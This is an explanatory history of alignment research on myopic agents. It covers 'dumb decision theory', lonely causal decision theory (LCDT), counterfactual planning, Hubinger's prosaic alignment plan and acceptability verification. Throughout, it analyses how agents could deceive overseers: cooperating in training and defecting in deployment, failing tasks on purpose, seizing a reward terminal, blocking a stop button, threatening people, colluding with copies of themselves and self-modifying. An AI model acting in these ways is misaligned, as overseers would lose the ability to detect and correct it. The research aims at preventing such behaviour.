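Most of these problems, Xu and Hubinger wrote, seem to come from the agent being "too smart". They suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory", or DDT, that would make an agent ignore the arguments for cooperating with its other selves. They called this property decision-theoretic myopia and distinguished it from time-limited myopia, which concerns only how much the agent values later rewards. They did not construct such a theory, but they listed five things it should make an agent do and compared the list with causal decision theory:

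| A DDT agent should | Does a causal agent do this? |
|---|---|
| Always defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's | Yes |
| Always try to cheat on acausal trades | Yes |
| Never reason about anthropic uncertainty | Possibly |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never turn itself into another kind of agent, or create one | No |

An acausal trade is a deal between agents with no causal contact, in which each does its part because it predicts the other will too. A DDT agent should pretend to be the kind of agent that keeps such deals, then break them. It should also be unable to commit itself in advance.

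For counterfactual mugging, the post refers to a card game. A player gets a high or low card and may show it to an opponent who knows how the player reasons. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. If the player never shows a card, the opponent always guesses one half and the player loses $0.25. Showing a low card reduces the loss to zero. But if the player always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so the player loses $1 with every high card. Showing low cards therefore raises the average loss to $0.50, but a DDT agent should still show them.

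Causal decision theory fails the last requirement because causal agents often do worse than updateless ones and can foresee this. A causal agent might expect to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor that will examine it tonight. If it commits now to leaving the $1,000 behind, it causes the predictor to fill the larger box, and it gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The agent will therefore make that commitment if it can, and will then no longer follow causal decision theory when it faces the problem.

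A discount factor of zero partly protects against this self-modification. A time-limited agent has no reason to modify itself for a reward in a later episode, but an agent that is myopic only between episodes still has a reason if the commitment and the reward fall within one long episode. A causal agent also gains nothing by committing to cooperate with agents that have already chosen, so the incentive to modify itself would not be enough to make it accept the deal with its predecessor about the button.

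Xu and Hubinger mentioned other possible starting points, including Stuart Armstrong's work on preventing acausal trade between oracles and a design by Michael Cohen and colleagues in which an agent plans using only the world model it considers most likely. With the altered button, an agent that sees a 40% chance that it is past step 1000 would normally refrain, because pressing is worth −3. Under Cohen's design, it would plan as though it were certainly not past step 1000, and so it would press. One commenter noted that this helps only when the agent thinks the troublesome possibility is unlikely. At 60%, the design would give the agent even more reason to refrain. Someone replied that the design didn't help much, but suggested that this kind of uncertainty might still be undesirable in an agent.

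The same commenter, who was planning to write about acausal trade, thought DDT might be the best option but felt "a sense of doom" about relying on it. It would mean controlling systems more capable than people by keeping them dumb in a few important ways, which the commenter compared to a wrestler holding a crocodile's mouth shut. A respondent answered that a DDT agent need not be dumb by its own standards. It might think that agents making acausal trades were giving up utility for nothing. The respondent also admitted that updateless agents will get more utility in the decision problems agents actually face in this universe.

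The commenter also thought that ensuring an agent followed DDT would be about as hard as aligning it. One example is the requirement about anthropic uncertainty, which Xu and Hubinger had described as agents always thinking they know who they are. An agent can meet that description while being quite sure that it is in a simulation, so the commenter proposed a stricter requirement. The agent must believe that it is on an original planet where life arose naturally, that humans created the agent, and that no other intelligence arranged those humans for some purpose. The commenter doubted that anyone could shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely.

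### What ordinary training already rewards

A later comment under the post argued that developers may get much of DDT without designing it when they use policy-gradient methods to train reward-seeking models (models that pursue reward for its own sake).

Suppose training counts only the current episode's reward, and a model presses the button with probability p. Its predecessor had the same policy, but training draws each action separately, so the chance that the predecessor pressed is p whatever the present agent does. Pressing therefore earns 1 − 10p on average and refraining earns −10p. Because pressing earns 1 more whatever p is, training raises p until every agent presses and each gets −9. Policy-gradient training compares the two actions while holding the policy fixed, unlike superrational reasoning, which treats a choice as evidence about the policy behind it.

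Selection among whole policies has the opposite effect. A policy that presses with probability p earns p − 10p = −9p per episode, so selection favors the one that never presses. The commenter therefore made an exception for population-based training, which had produced cooperation in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. With other training methods, the commenter expected reward-seeking models not to collude, provided developers trained them in sufficiently similar situations with several agents.

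Work on training several agents together gives this some support. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early attempts to train small neural networks in social dilemmas produced greedy strategies that were worse than cooperation. But an algorithm called LOLA, which accounts for how the agents' learning affects one another, can find tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Whether training favors defection therefore depends on how the algorithm accounts for the other agents' learning.

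The commenter thought that current training methods also favor refusing counterfactual muggings and breaking the deal in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, a driver who can read intentions will rescue a traveler stranded in a desert only if the traveler will pay on reaching town. Once there, the traveler gains nothing by paying, so a method that rewards the decision in town only for what follows it will favor keeping the money.

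Two of the five requirements remained doubtful. One concern was anthropic capture, in which a model concludes that it is probably in a simulation and acts to please whoever is running it. Training would do little or nothing to change this reasoning if, as the commenter guessed, pleasing the simulator and earning the training reward require the same actions. The other concern was self-modification, because the commenter expected long-term values to prevail once a model reasons for long enough.

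The commenter restricted the argument to models that do not protect a goal of their own from training, so it does not cover deceptively aligned models, which myopia was originally meant to exclude. A deceptively aligned model would also defect in these games whenever defecting scored well, because scoring well lets it keep its goal. Developers therefore could not use training results to tell the two kinds of model apart. Redwood Research was also reluctant to rely on collusion being difficult, and called the arguments that it is difficult "very fragile".

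Hubinger still wanted an overseer to inspect the model itself, but the overseer could not learn what to look for from the puzzles behind DDT. Within months, researchers replaced tests like Newcomb's problem with decision problems modeled directly on imitation and deceptive alignment. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* explains that the earlier tests obscured the tradeoff between capability and deception.

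## August 2021: Lonely causal decision theory

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, and Hubinger proposed lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, in August 2021. They wrote that developers would ideally forbid only deception, but nobody could define it precisely enough, and overseers would miss cases anyway. A painting program, for instance, can find a work to plagiarize more easily than a judge can discover what it copied. Shimi and Hubinger therefore looked for a broader property that would exclude deception, though also some harmless behavior.

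Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) was designed to work without a fixed time horizon. A short horizon might make the agent useless, a long one might leave room for deception, and nobody knew how to choose the right length. An LCDT agent may look years ahead, but it chooses as if its actions cannot affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones.

### How an LCDT agent decides

As *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes it, the agent starts from a causal diagram of its situation in which every agent's decisions are already marked. It then takes four steps:

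1. Find every path of arrows from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones.
2. Delete the last arrow in each of these paths.
3. Give each decision that has lost an arrow a fixed probability distribution. To calculate it, the agent assumes fixed probabilities for its own present action, called a prior, and averages the other agent's responses over them.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram.

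Suppose a program gains 1 unit of utility from a person's approval. Flattering the person lowers its utility by 0.1 and raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.9. If the program's prior probability of flattery is 0.25, the fixed chance of approval is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

| | Value of flattering | Value of not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| LCDT agent | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 |

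Only the causal agent flatters. The prior makes no difference here because it adds the same amount to both options. It matters only when the agent can affect a later outcome without going through another agent, and an agent further along also affects that outcome.

If the diagram represents the person as a mechanism, with no part marked as an agent's decision, the LCDT agent has no arrow to delete, so it compares 0.8 with 0.5 and flatters. When the arrow is deleted, the agent does not flatter, but it would also skip careful work that carried the same penalty as flattery and had the same effect on approval.

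*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that an ordinary causal decision theory agent, playing a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, treats the twin's chance of cooperating as fixed because its own action has no effect on the twin. An LCDT agent does the same even with agents who will see its action and respond to it.

The agent can know about its influence, because it deletes the arrows only when it makes a choice. Its model of the world can therefore stay accurate and keep improving. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that an agent able to build such a model would realize that the missing arrows belonged there. Hubinger replied that the agent should know about them and not care. To stop using LCDT, the agent would first have to decide to modify itself, and LCDT gives it no reason to, because an LCDT agent treats its later decisions as beyond its influence.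 This stability was one of the requirements for a "dumb" decision theory, and causal decision theory lacks it.

### The test problems

Shimi and Hubinger compared LCDT with causal decision theory on small problems meant to resemble imitation, approval and deception. The utilities in these problems are the agent's own, not rewards from training.

| Problem | Desired behavior | Causal agent | LCDT agent |
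|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Match the human's likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| Iterated imitation | Match the human in every round | Fails the early rounds on purpose | Does so |
| Approval calculated directly from the action | Take the approved action | Does so | Does so |
| Approval given by a human | Take the approved action | Does so | Is indifferent |
| Imitating HCH | Match HCH's answer | Does so | Does so |
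| Imitation or approval, with a chance to self-modify | Leave itself alone | Does so | Does so |
| Imitating HCH, with a chance to self-modify | Leave itself and its model of HCH alone | Changes the model | Does so |
| (N,M)-deception | Always defect | Sometimes cooperates | Does so |

In the basic imitation problem, a human takes one action with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, and the agent earns 1 for matching. The agent's choice doesn't affect the human's, so LCDT has no causal link to delete, and an LCDT agent picks the likelier action, as a causal agent does. The problem is easy, but Shimi and Hubinger found that some other candidates for a myopic decision theory failed problems like it.

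Iterated imitation gives the agent a reason to fail the early rounds. The agent knows what the human will do in every round except the last. If the agent gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the human copies its action in the last round. Otherwise the human acts at random. With ten rounds, where each early match is worth 1 and a match in the last round is worth 100, matching whenever possible earns 9 + 50 = 59 on average. Failing the first nine rounds earns 100, so a causal agent fails them. An LCDT agent deletes the arrows from each of its actions to the human's last action, so it expects to gain nothing by failing and matches the human in all nine early rounds.

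In the self-modification problems, the agent can first choose the algorithm that will make its later decision. An LCDT agent treats that later decision as independent of what it does now, so it expects no benefit from changing the algorithm. Shimi and Hubinger assumed that an indifferent agent would do nothing, because that takes the least effort. In the HCH version, the agent can also alter its internal model of HCH. A causal agent rewrites the model so that HCH always gives the same answer, which makes HCH trivial to match. This resembles the far-sighted imitator Hubinger worried about in 2019, which returned blank pages to make a human easier to predict.

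### Deception without a memory

The (N,M)-deception problem has N training steps, where an overseer checks the agent's action, followed by M deployment steps with no overseer. At each step the agent can cooperate or defect, but it can't tell which step it is at. Defecting ends the run and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment. Cooperating takes the agent to the next step, and cooperating at the last step earns 0. Shimi and Hubinger wanted the agent to defect every time, because an agent with bad incentives that defects in training reveals those incentives while developers can still act.

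For the (1,1) version, they wrote that most analyses give a causal agent a one-third probability of defecting. That figure does not fit their payoffs. An agent that defects with probability q at each step earns on average

q × 1 + (1 − q)q × 4 + (1 − q)² × 0 = 5q − 4q²

This is highest at q = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. One third is the answer to the original puzzle, in which an absent-minded driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both.

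Their conclusion still holds after the correction, because always defecting earns only 1. For any number of training and deployment steps, an agent that cooperates with probability r at each step has an average utility of 1 + rᴺ(3 − 4rᴹ), which is above 1 whenever r is positive and rᴹ is below 3/4. Some cooperation is therefore always better than none.

An LCDT agent deletes the arrow from its action to the overseer in its causal model, so it expects cooperating and defecting to turn out equally well if it is in training. If it is in deployment, defecting is better. Since it can't tell which it is in, any chance of deployment makes defecting the better choice, and it defects at the first step, where the overseer can see it.

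Hubinger described the aim as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training, so that developers can keep adjusting it until it behaves well in training and then trust it. The test does not quite achieve this because it relies on the agent being unsure whether it is in training or deployment. An LCDT agent that recognized training would be indifferent there and might cooperate by chance, then defect once it recognized deployment. Its good behavior in training would mislead developers even though it had no motive to hide anything.

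Shimi and Hubinger had originally planned to present several myopic decision theories, but the others did worse:

- One variant deleted arrows only after a path had passed through a set number N of other decisions. Even at N = 1, the agent deceived in iterated imitation and modified itself in most problems that allowed it.
- Another assumed that every other agent was also "lonely". It could not model HCH, whose members have to influence one another.
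- Two paranoid variants assumed that other agents would do whatever hurt the agent most, either with or without seeing its action first. This left the agent indifferent in several problems and seemed likely to make it useless in practice.

### An agent that can't ask for help

LCDT performs worst when the agent can succeed only by influencing people. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", because it doesn't expect the request to change what the human does. Koen Holtman, a systems researcher who compared LCDT with his own designs in the discussion, noted that it would be useless for ordinary reinforcement learning with a human supplying the reward, because every policy would look equally good to the agent. If the reward came from a sensor that the diagram didn't mark as an agent, LCDT might perform well and would reduce the incentive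 to manipulate bystanders.

An agent can avoid manipulating bystanders and still harm them. Joe Collman, another participant, pointed out that an LCDT agent would accept an arbitrarily bad effect on other agents' decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger replied that LCDT was meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, not necessarily an aligned one, and that an agent inclined to delete itself would do so in training, where developers could see and correct the problem. Collman accepted that LCDT might prevent deception, but doubted that developers would ever find a model that behaved acceptably, because almost any goal would lead an LCDT agent to disregard its effects on people.

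In response, Hubinger proposed giving the agent the goal of imitating HCH. HCH wouldn't delete itself, so a good imitation of it wouldn't either, and the agent can match HCH's answer without influencing anyone. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* relies on this use to argue that LCDT agents could be competitive. A reader objected that such an agent must consider long-term consequences, because HCH does. Shimi replied that the simulator may work through HCH's long-term plans to predict HCH's next answer, but its own goal doesn't depend on whether those plans succeed. For the same reason, if HCH is deceptive, the simulator will reproduce the deception. Shimi was less sure than Hubinger that HCH would be safe to simulate.

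Collman then found a difficulty with the simulation itself. Suppose an LCDT agent builds an internal simulation that gives the same answers as HCH. If HCH behaves like an agent, so does the simulation, and a reliable test for agents should mark it as one. The LCDT agent would then ignore the effects of its adjustments to the simulation and could not sensibly improve it. If the test doesn't mark the simulation because no single part of it is an agent, it might also miss a human whom the LCDT agent represents as a collection of parts, which would let the LCDT agent manipulate that human.

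Hubinger called this "a real concern". He suggested that an LCDT agent would try to simulate HCH without running any agents internally, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently. This objection is more damaging than the one about the door because imitating HCH was the main use proposed for LCDT.

### Planning in a deliberately wrong world

Holtman saw LCDT as a case of counterfactual planning, the design approach in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. A counterfactual planner learns about the real world, constructs a planning world that differs from it in some chosen way, finds the best action there and performs that action in reality. One simple counterfactual planner acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never develops new capabilities whose benefits would come after that horizon, which makes it easier to oversee. Mistakes in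 its reward function about the distant future also matter less.

Another example is an agent with a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. The agent can make 10 paperclips, for 10 points under the current function, or use the step to type in a new function that awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points at every later step. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function, and it would fight people for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's agent plans in a world where the current reward function scores all future steps, whatever anyone types. Typing in the new function then earns nothing extra, so the agent makes paperclips. People can still correct the agent because it builds a new planning world at each step from the function then in the terminal.

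LCDT works for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if it lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. An LCDT agent breaks every such path that runs through another agent's decision.

Their own remedy for the manipulative recommender breaks the path by changing the objective instead. They would reward the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer help the system, and it could plan with an accurate diagram. Under LCDT, manipulation would still work, and the agent avoids it only because it plans as if manipulation wouldn't work.

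Removing one incentive for an agent to interfere with people's controls can leave others. In Holtman's example, the agent doesn't care what people type into the terminal, but it may still melt the terminal down to make more paperclips. He suggested placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. If a stop button has no effect in the planning world, the agent has no direct reason to keep people from pressing it. But it might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and block access to the button first so that they take the threat seriously. An LCDT agent would not make threats to change people's decisions, though it could still take apart equipment that people need.

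Holtman also argued that the prior matters more than Shimi and Hubinger suggested. Holtman's example was a soccer-playing robot that usually shoots left, facing a goalkeeper who has learned this over many games. With a realistic prior over its own shots, the robot expects the keeper to go left and so shoots right. Holtman thought this might count as deception and suggested a random prior, which would give the robot no expectation to exploit. Shimi thought the shot revealed what the robot wanted and concealed nothing. Shimi pointed out that in Holtman's original version, where keeper and robot move at the same time, there was no arrow to delete. Holtman agreed and restricted the example to repeated games.

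Holtman concluded that LCDT could be a useful safety mechanism but would not suppress all deception. He thought a short time horizon or very heavy discounting would be equally useful and imperfect.

### The burnt kite

Collman's main objection was that deleting the arrows can leave an agent with a contradictory picture of the world. Suppose someone is flying a kite, and an LCDT agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. The agent's prior gives burning the kite a probability of 10%, so it assigns a 90% probability to the person having a kite to fly. It has to keep that 90% estimate even when it considers burning the kite.

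Collman thought this could mean either that the agent believes burning the kite does nothing, or that it believes the kite is gone and the person is probably still flying it. Such cases are common, because almost any action with consequences changes what someone can later do. An agent that believes it cannot affect other agents' options should conclude that it cannot affect much.

Hubinger accepted the contradiction because it appears only at the moment of decision and doesn't interfere with learning. Shimi saw no need to handle such cases well, since simulating HCH doesn't require changing anyone's options. Holtman noted that the altered model would still give every action a score. For example, the person in the planning world might mime flying an invisible kite. The danger is that the agent would base real actions on such nonsense. Holtman thought his own planning worlds made more sense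 because they change only the software inside the agent and leave the physical world intact.

Collman later found that an LCDT agent's choice can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Deletion looks useful if an arrow runs directly from "delete yourself" to "free memory", but pointless if the path runs through "memory used by your future self", which LCDT holds fixed. Both diagrams describe the same computer, and an agent using ordinary causal decision theory would choose the same action with either.

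Collman suggested routing every effect of an action through a prediction of what other agents will be able to do, and treating that prediction as part of an agent. This would remove the contradiction, but the LCDT agent would then believe that most of its actions do almost nothing. For example, it would expect its attempt to burn the kite to fail.

### Plans that pass through no one

LCDT also permits some plans that depend on the agent's own later actions. For example, an LCDT agent may start building a paperclip factory today if it expects to continue tomorrow. It assumes that starting won't affect tomorrow's decision, but it expects the half-built factory to still be there, because that effect doesn't pass through any agent's decision. If starting lowers utility by 1 and a finished factory adds 10, the agent starts whenever its prior probability of finishing the job is above 10%.

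Byrnes saw a dilemma in choosing the agent's prior over its own future decisions. If designers give the agent a prior that it will do nothing after its present action, it never starts the factory, but it also never gathers information or thinks a problem through, because the value of those steps also depends on later ones. If they give it a prior that it will keep making decisions much as it does now, long-term planning returns. Shimi accepted this as a problem for LCDT agents that solve problems directly, but thought that LCDT agents could still think things through when simulating another system. Where the prior should come from remained open.

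An LCDT agent can also change the results of a person's decision without influencing the decision itself. In Collman's example, the agent predicts which of two buttons someone will press and swaps the wiring. Shimi classed this as open defection, since the agent has no reason to hide the swap. Collman agreed that it wouldn't try to hide it, but pointed out that developers can train away only the tampering they notice, so the cases that remain would be the ones they had missed.

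Another reader raised the problem of anthropic uncertainty again. A hostile agent could run 1,000 simulated copies of the LCDT agent and reward them for some action. The LCDT agent, unsure whether it was one of the copies, might then take that action. A few lines of code could check what each copy did and give the reward. No reasonable test would classify that code as an agent, so LCDT would leave the arrow in place. The reader suggested giving the agent better beliefs or using a different decision theory.

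One commenter thought the word "myopia" was misleading because an LCDT agent can plan far ahead. Shimi suggested "selective myopia" and "agent myopia" instead, but the commenter recommended starting over.

### Which parts of the world are agents?

Every result in favor of LCDT assumes that someone has correctly marked which parts of the model are agents. Shimi and Hubinger wrote that all its guarantees disappear without this. Marking agents is easy in a hand-drawn diagram, but Holtman noted that in a model learned from data, a single variable might represent the vases, the conveyor belts and the people in a room. He thought even imperfect marking would suppress some kinds of manipulation. Another commenter expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to get around the marking. It might accept that it can never influence an agent, and then notice that certain inputs to "deterministic biological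 neural nets" tend to produce results it wants.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that a model might mark agents on its own. Large language models, for instance, have to reproduce text that constantly refers to what people want and intend. An LCDT agent could also learn to imitate how humans identify agents. People tend to see agents where there are none, so most of the errors would be of this safer kind.

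A year later, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed an experimental test that counts something as an agent if it would change its behavior when its actions have different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead and let the mouse learn about the change, it starts going left. If they also stop its choice from affecting where it ends up, it no longer responds to the cheese, which shows that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

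Their algorithm uses such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They proved that it gives the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that experimenters can set each relationship in the system as they like.

The definition reliably counts humans as agents, as LCDT requires, but its results for machines are less convenient. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with its designers is. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement-learning process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts once training stops. If an LCDT agent tested systems apart from their designers or training process, it might not mark its own future decisions as an agent's, and could then deceive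 for their benefit. If it included the designers or training process, it might conclude that it can't affect a room's temperature by adjusting a thermostat.

A further problem with the test, according to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is that the algorithm needs separate variables for the rules that govern each part of a system, but researchers can draw essentially the same model without them. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only if the model includes these variables. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice.

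### What an overseer could check

In 2019 Hubinger had asked overseers to look for a stop-gradient somewhere in a model's picture of the world, without specifying where. LCDT places it on the arrows in the model's causal diagram that lead into other agents' decisions and the model's own later decisions. Shimi and Hubinger thought that if a stronger version of LCDT could mark agents cleanly, an overseer might be able to check whether the model makes decisions by something like LCDT and whether its causal diagram, including which parts it marks as agents, is satisfactory.

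A model could fail this check and still be myopic, because other decision rules may also be myopic. Shimi and Hubinger also suggested that developers might build LCDT into a system from the start, by training a model of the world at several levels of detail and adding the decision rule on top. An overseer would then know how the system made its choices, but would still have to check whether the world model marked the right things as agents.

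## Late 2021 to 2023: Why the research slowed

Three months after proposing LCDT, Hubinger (2021) published *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, which made myopia the first step of a complete plan for safe AI using existing machine-learning methods ("prosaic" alignment). The post responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, who was deeply pessimistic about such plans. In the comments, Yudkowsky and others disputed whether a system capable of changing the world could be myopic at all. Only a few attempts to define or verify myopia followed.

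### The plan

Researchers would first describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do whatever people want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. Hubinger's best guess was myopic agents that care only about their next action. Researchers would then need a test for whether a model belongs to this class, though the test would only have to work on models that are not yet deceptive. Developers would use the test early in training to steer the model into the class, then use only training steps that keep it there.

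If every step preserves myopia, the final model is myopic, however capable it becomes. Developers could then find its remaining faults by ordinary testing, because a model with no incentive to deceive should behave the same in tests as elsewhere. Hubinger hoped the leading AI company would adopt the method and others would copy it.

He presented this as a long shot, but one with no fundamental obstacle. He guessed that the test would be the hardest part and that describing the class would be one of the easiest. Yudkowsky thought describing the class was the real problem, and compared discussing the later steps to discussing what the mice will do once someone has put a bell on the cat.

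### Where the long-term reasoning goes

Yudkowsky's example of a task big enough to matter was designing a system of molecular machines. The machines have to work together over hours and days, so any system that designs them has to think ahead. A computer's plans can be far-sighted even though its transistors contain no models of the future.

The commenter TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law. If a system's plans succeed at bringing about particular distant results, the system must have reasoned about distant results somewhere. Yudkowsky endorsed this version. Alex Turner later supported it with the example of someone who wants to be sure of reaching a store when one of two roads may be closed. Turner argued that the person's plan has to respond to a closure, and that a plan to change the world has to respond to far more surprises.

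Hubinger accepted the law but thought it didn't apply to what he meant by myopia. Like Shimi in the LCDT discussion, he argued that an agent imitating HCH, the endless tree of consultations, reasons about distant consequences only to work out what HCH would answer. If someone asked how to protect a town from floods for the next century, the imitator would have to consider how various dams would hold up, because HCH would. But if it discovered that HCH would overlook a crack and recommend a dam that would later burst, it would still recommend that dam.

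The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that the two sides disagreed about whether a myopic solver can solve a problem that inherently requires looking far ahead. Hubinger said it could. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that the far-sightedness had just moved into HCH, which would then be dangerous or, more likely, too weak to do the job. Hubinger agreed that HCH was probably too weak but didn't think it was dangerous. He proposed giving the myopic agent a stronger goal, such as finding the hypothesis with the best combination of initial plausibility, as judged by HCH, and fit to the data.

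Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested leaving the long-term planning to people. A computer could search through every arrangement of 100 atoms for the one that best transmits a turning force, and engineers could design a machine from such parts. This satisfies the conservation law without a far-sighted AI, but the engineers would have to do much of the work that people wanted the AI to do.

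A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, objected that an imitator that copies a powerful process closely also copies any deception in it, while one that copies it loosely probably loses the abilities that made the process worth copying. Hubinger replied that the imitator should copy only something that isn't deceptive. Developers would still need the imitator because HCH itself would take too many resources to run.

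dxu asked what myopia adds if HCH is already safe. Steven Byrnes answered on Hubinger's behalf that HCH is only an idea, and developers have to train a real network to approximate it. That training could produce a model that schemes about its own training, which myopia is meant to prevent. A myopic model can plan as far ahead as HCH does when predicting HCH's answers, but it does not plan for what happens to itself.

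On this account, myopia rules out one failure, and everything else depends on HCH. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, described the plan as copying a trusted person called Bob and running the copy a million times faster. Yudkowsky replied that the copies would be imperfect and would kill everyone if they did vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this was a good objection to training a network to act like Bob, because the network would probably have some other goal that happened to produce similar behavior. His plan instead required a network whose actual goal was to imitate.

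### Is such a goal natural?

TekhneMakre doubted that training would find such a network. They argued that a system that understands distant consequences well enough to predict HCH already has most of what it needs to pursue distant goals of its own, and expected it to do so by "strong default". Hubinger agreed that this was the default but did not think it was unavoidable. He asked how a model whose goal was to imitate him would end up deceiving anyone.

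TekhneMakre replied that it plausibly wouldn't, provided that it was trying only to imitate him, its methods didn't introduce other goals, and training never made it malign. But even the first condition seemed barely coherent, because imitating a person requires pursuing many other things along the way, such as organizing one's own thinking. Hubinger said that LCDT satisfied the first two conditions. He considered the third the hardest part of the plan.

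Ngo asked, as he had in 2020, why a network trained to imitate HCH wouldn't adopt HCH's goals. Hubinger conceded that training alone would probably produce the wrong goal, but said the plan's other steps were meant to prevent this. Ngo then asked why myopia should be any more natural than obeying humans.

Hubinger's first reason was that people already know how to build weak myopic optimizers, whereas nobody knows how to build even a weak optimizer that obeys humans. Ngo asked which optimizers he had in mind, and the thread contains no reply. The second reason was that LCDT makes specifying myopia no harder than specifying agency, because an LCDT agent ignores its influence on agents' decisions. Hubinger expected to find simpler specifications.

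This sets an upper bound on the complexity of myopia, but the bound is useful only if agency is simple to specify and LCDT works. Hubinger himself thought LCDT was less natural than he would like because it needs a definition of an agent, and he didn't expect the final solution to look much like it. Collman repeated his objection from August that an LCDT agent would reason badly about any agent-like parts of its simulation of HCH. He thought LCDT would remove the incentive to deceive but would be "too broken to do anything useful".

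Hubinger hoped to replace LCDT with something based on a Cartesian boundary, the line across which observations enter an agent and actions leave it. The agent's goal would concern only what it sends across that line. Yudkowsky asked why this would stop the agent from acquiring more computers to imitate better. Hubinger cited a proof by Turner that the general tendency to seek power disappears when goals concern sequences of actions and observations instead of states of the world. Some particular goals of this kind can still reward seeking power. A more direct argument applies to an imitator that cares only about its present answer. If it ordered more computers, that order would be its answer, and a bad one unless HCH would order them too.

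### Counting bits

Training tends to favor simpler models, so a calculation could in principle settle part of this dispute. Vivek Hebbar, who had suggested in the thread that the participants hold a debate, attempted such a calculation under Hubinger's mentorship. In *How complex are myopic imitators?*, Hebbar (2022) compared the lengths of programs that a network might implement, including myopic imitators and deceptive models that do equally well in training.

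Hebbar first defined myopia for a system in which some parts propose candidate answers and others, called evaluators, choose among them. An evaluator is a "decision point" if the candidate it chooses could become the system's final output. The system is myopic if no decision point chooses based on long-term consequences. A far-sighted evaluator inside the system's model of a human isn't a decision point, because it chooses what the modeled human does, not what the system outputs.

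This specifies the location of the long-term reasoning that TekhneMakre and Yudkowsky said must exist somewhere. But it requires candidate answers to be cleanly separated from other information, and it does not account for any selection while the system generates candidates. Hebbar was also unsure whether LCDT agents were myopic in the same sense.

The calculation assumes that training picks at random among programs that fit the data perfectly, and that each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's chances. A program 20 bits longer than another is therefore about a million times less likely. Reusing a part adds fewer bits if the network already uses it often, because an efficient code represents common parts with fewer bits. A part that appears half as often takes one more bit. This favors an imitator, because a network that has learned from human writing already has a model of how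 people respond and can reuse it.

An imitator that makes mistakes has to memorize corrections, which add to its length. If it is 100 bits shorter than a deceptive model before corrections but needs 120 bits of them, it ends up 20 bits longer, and the odds then favor the deceptive model by about a million to one.

Myopic imitators usually won under these assumptions. One of the two leading candidates simply imitated humans, but it sometimes lost because it couldn't exploit a flaw in the training measure. The other predicted the contents of the training set, and in some cases would behave terribly outside it.

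Hebbar was "quite confident" that the assumptions did not hold for the deep-learning systems of the time, which seemed to work more like collections of circuits that interpolate between examples than like compact programs. He offered the method as the main contribution. The philosopher Carlsmith later complained, in the report *Scheming AIs*, that discussions of simplicity were often vague about what the term meant. Hebbar had chosen a definition, but nobody knew whether training favored models that were simple by that definition.

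He also worried that publishing the comparison could change its result. A program that takes 60 bits to write out might take only about 40 to name if it were among the trillion best-known things, so describing a deceptive program online could make it easier for a future network to find. He therefore put the second half of the analysis in a separate document and disguised the link to keep web crawlers away. One reader of *How complex are myopic imitators?* commented that the split had probably made it much less accessible.

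### A halted agenda

Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter on the November plan, thought it was circular. The test for myopia works only on models that aren't deceptive, but at some point in training the next model will be capable of deception. Developers would seem to need some other assurance that the model isn't deceptive before they could trust the test, and if they had that assurance, they might not need the test.

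*Acceptability Verification: A Research Agenda*, which David Udell and Hubinger posted in July 2022 on the forum LessWrong, contains a possible answer, which is to catch a model after it stops being myopic and before it becomes deceptive. The agenda sorts models by whether they are safe, in the weak sense of not being catastrophic, whether they are acceptable, and whether the overseer judges them acceptable. With myopia as the standard for acceptability, five kinds of model are possible if two basic conditions hold:

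| Kind of model | Safe? | Myopic? | Does the overseer judge it myopic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buffer, rejected by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buffer, rejected correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous and detected | No | No | No |
| Dangerous and undetected | No | No | Yes |

The two basic conditions are that every myopic model is safe and that the overseer never mistakes a safe but far-sighted model for a myopic one. The overseer is allowed to misjudge dangerous models, because training is supposed to avoid them. Training must therefore start outside the dangerous group, never jump from a usable model to a dangerous one in a single step, and always move models in the buffer away from danger.

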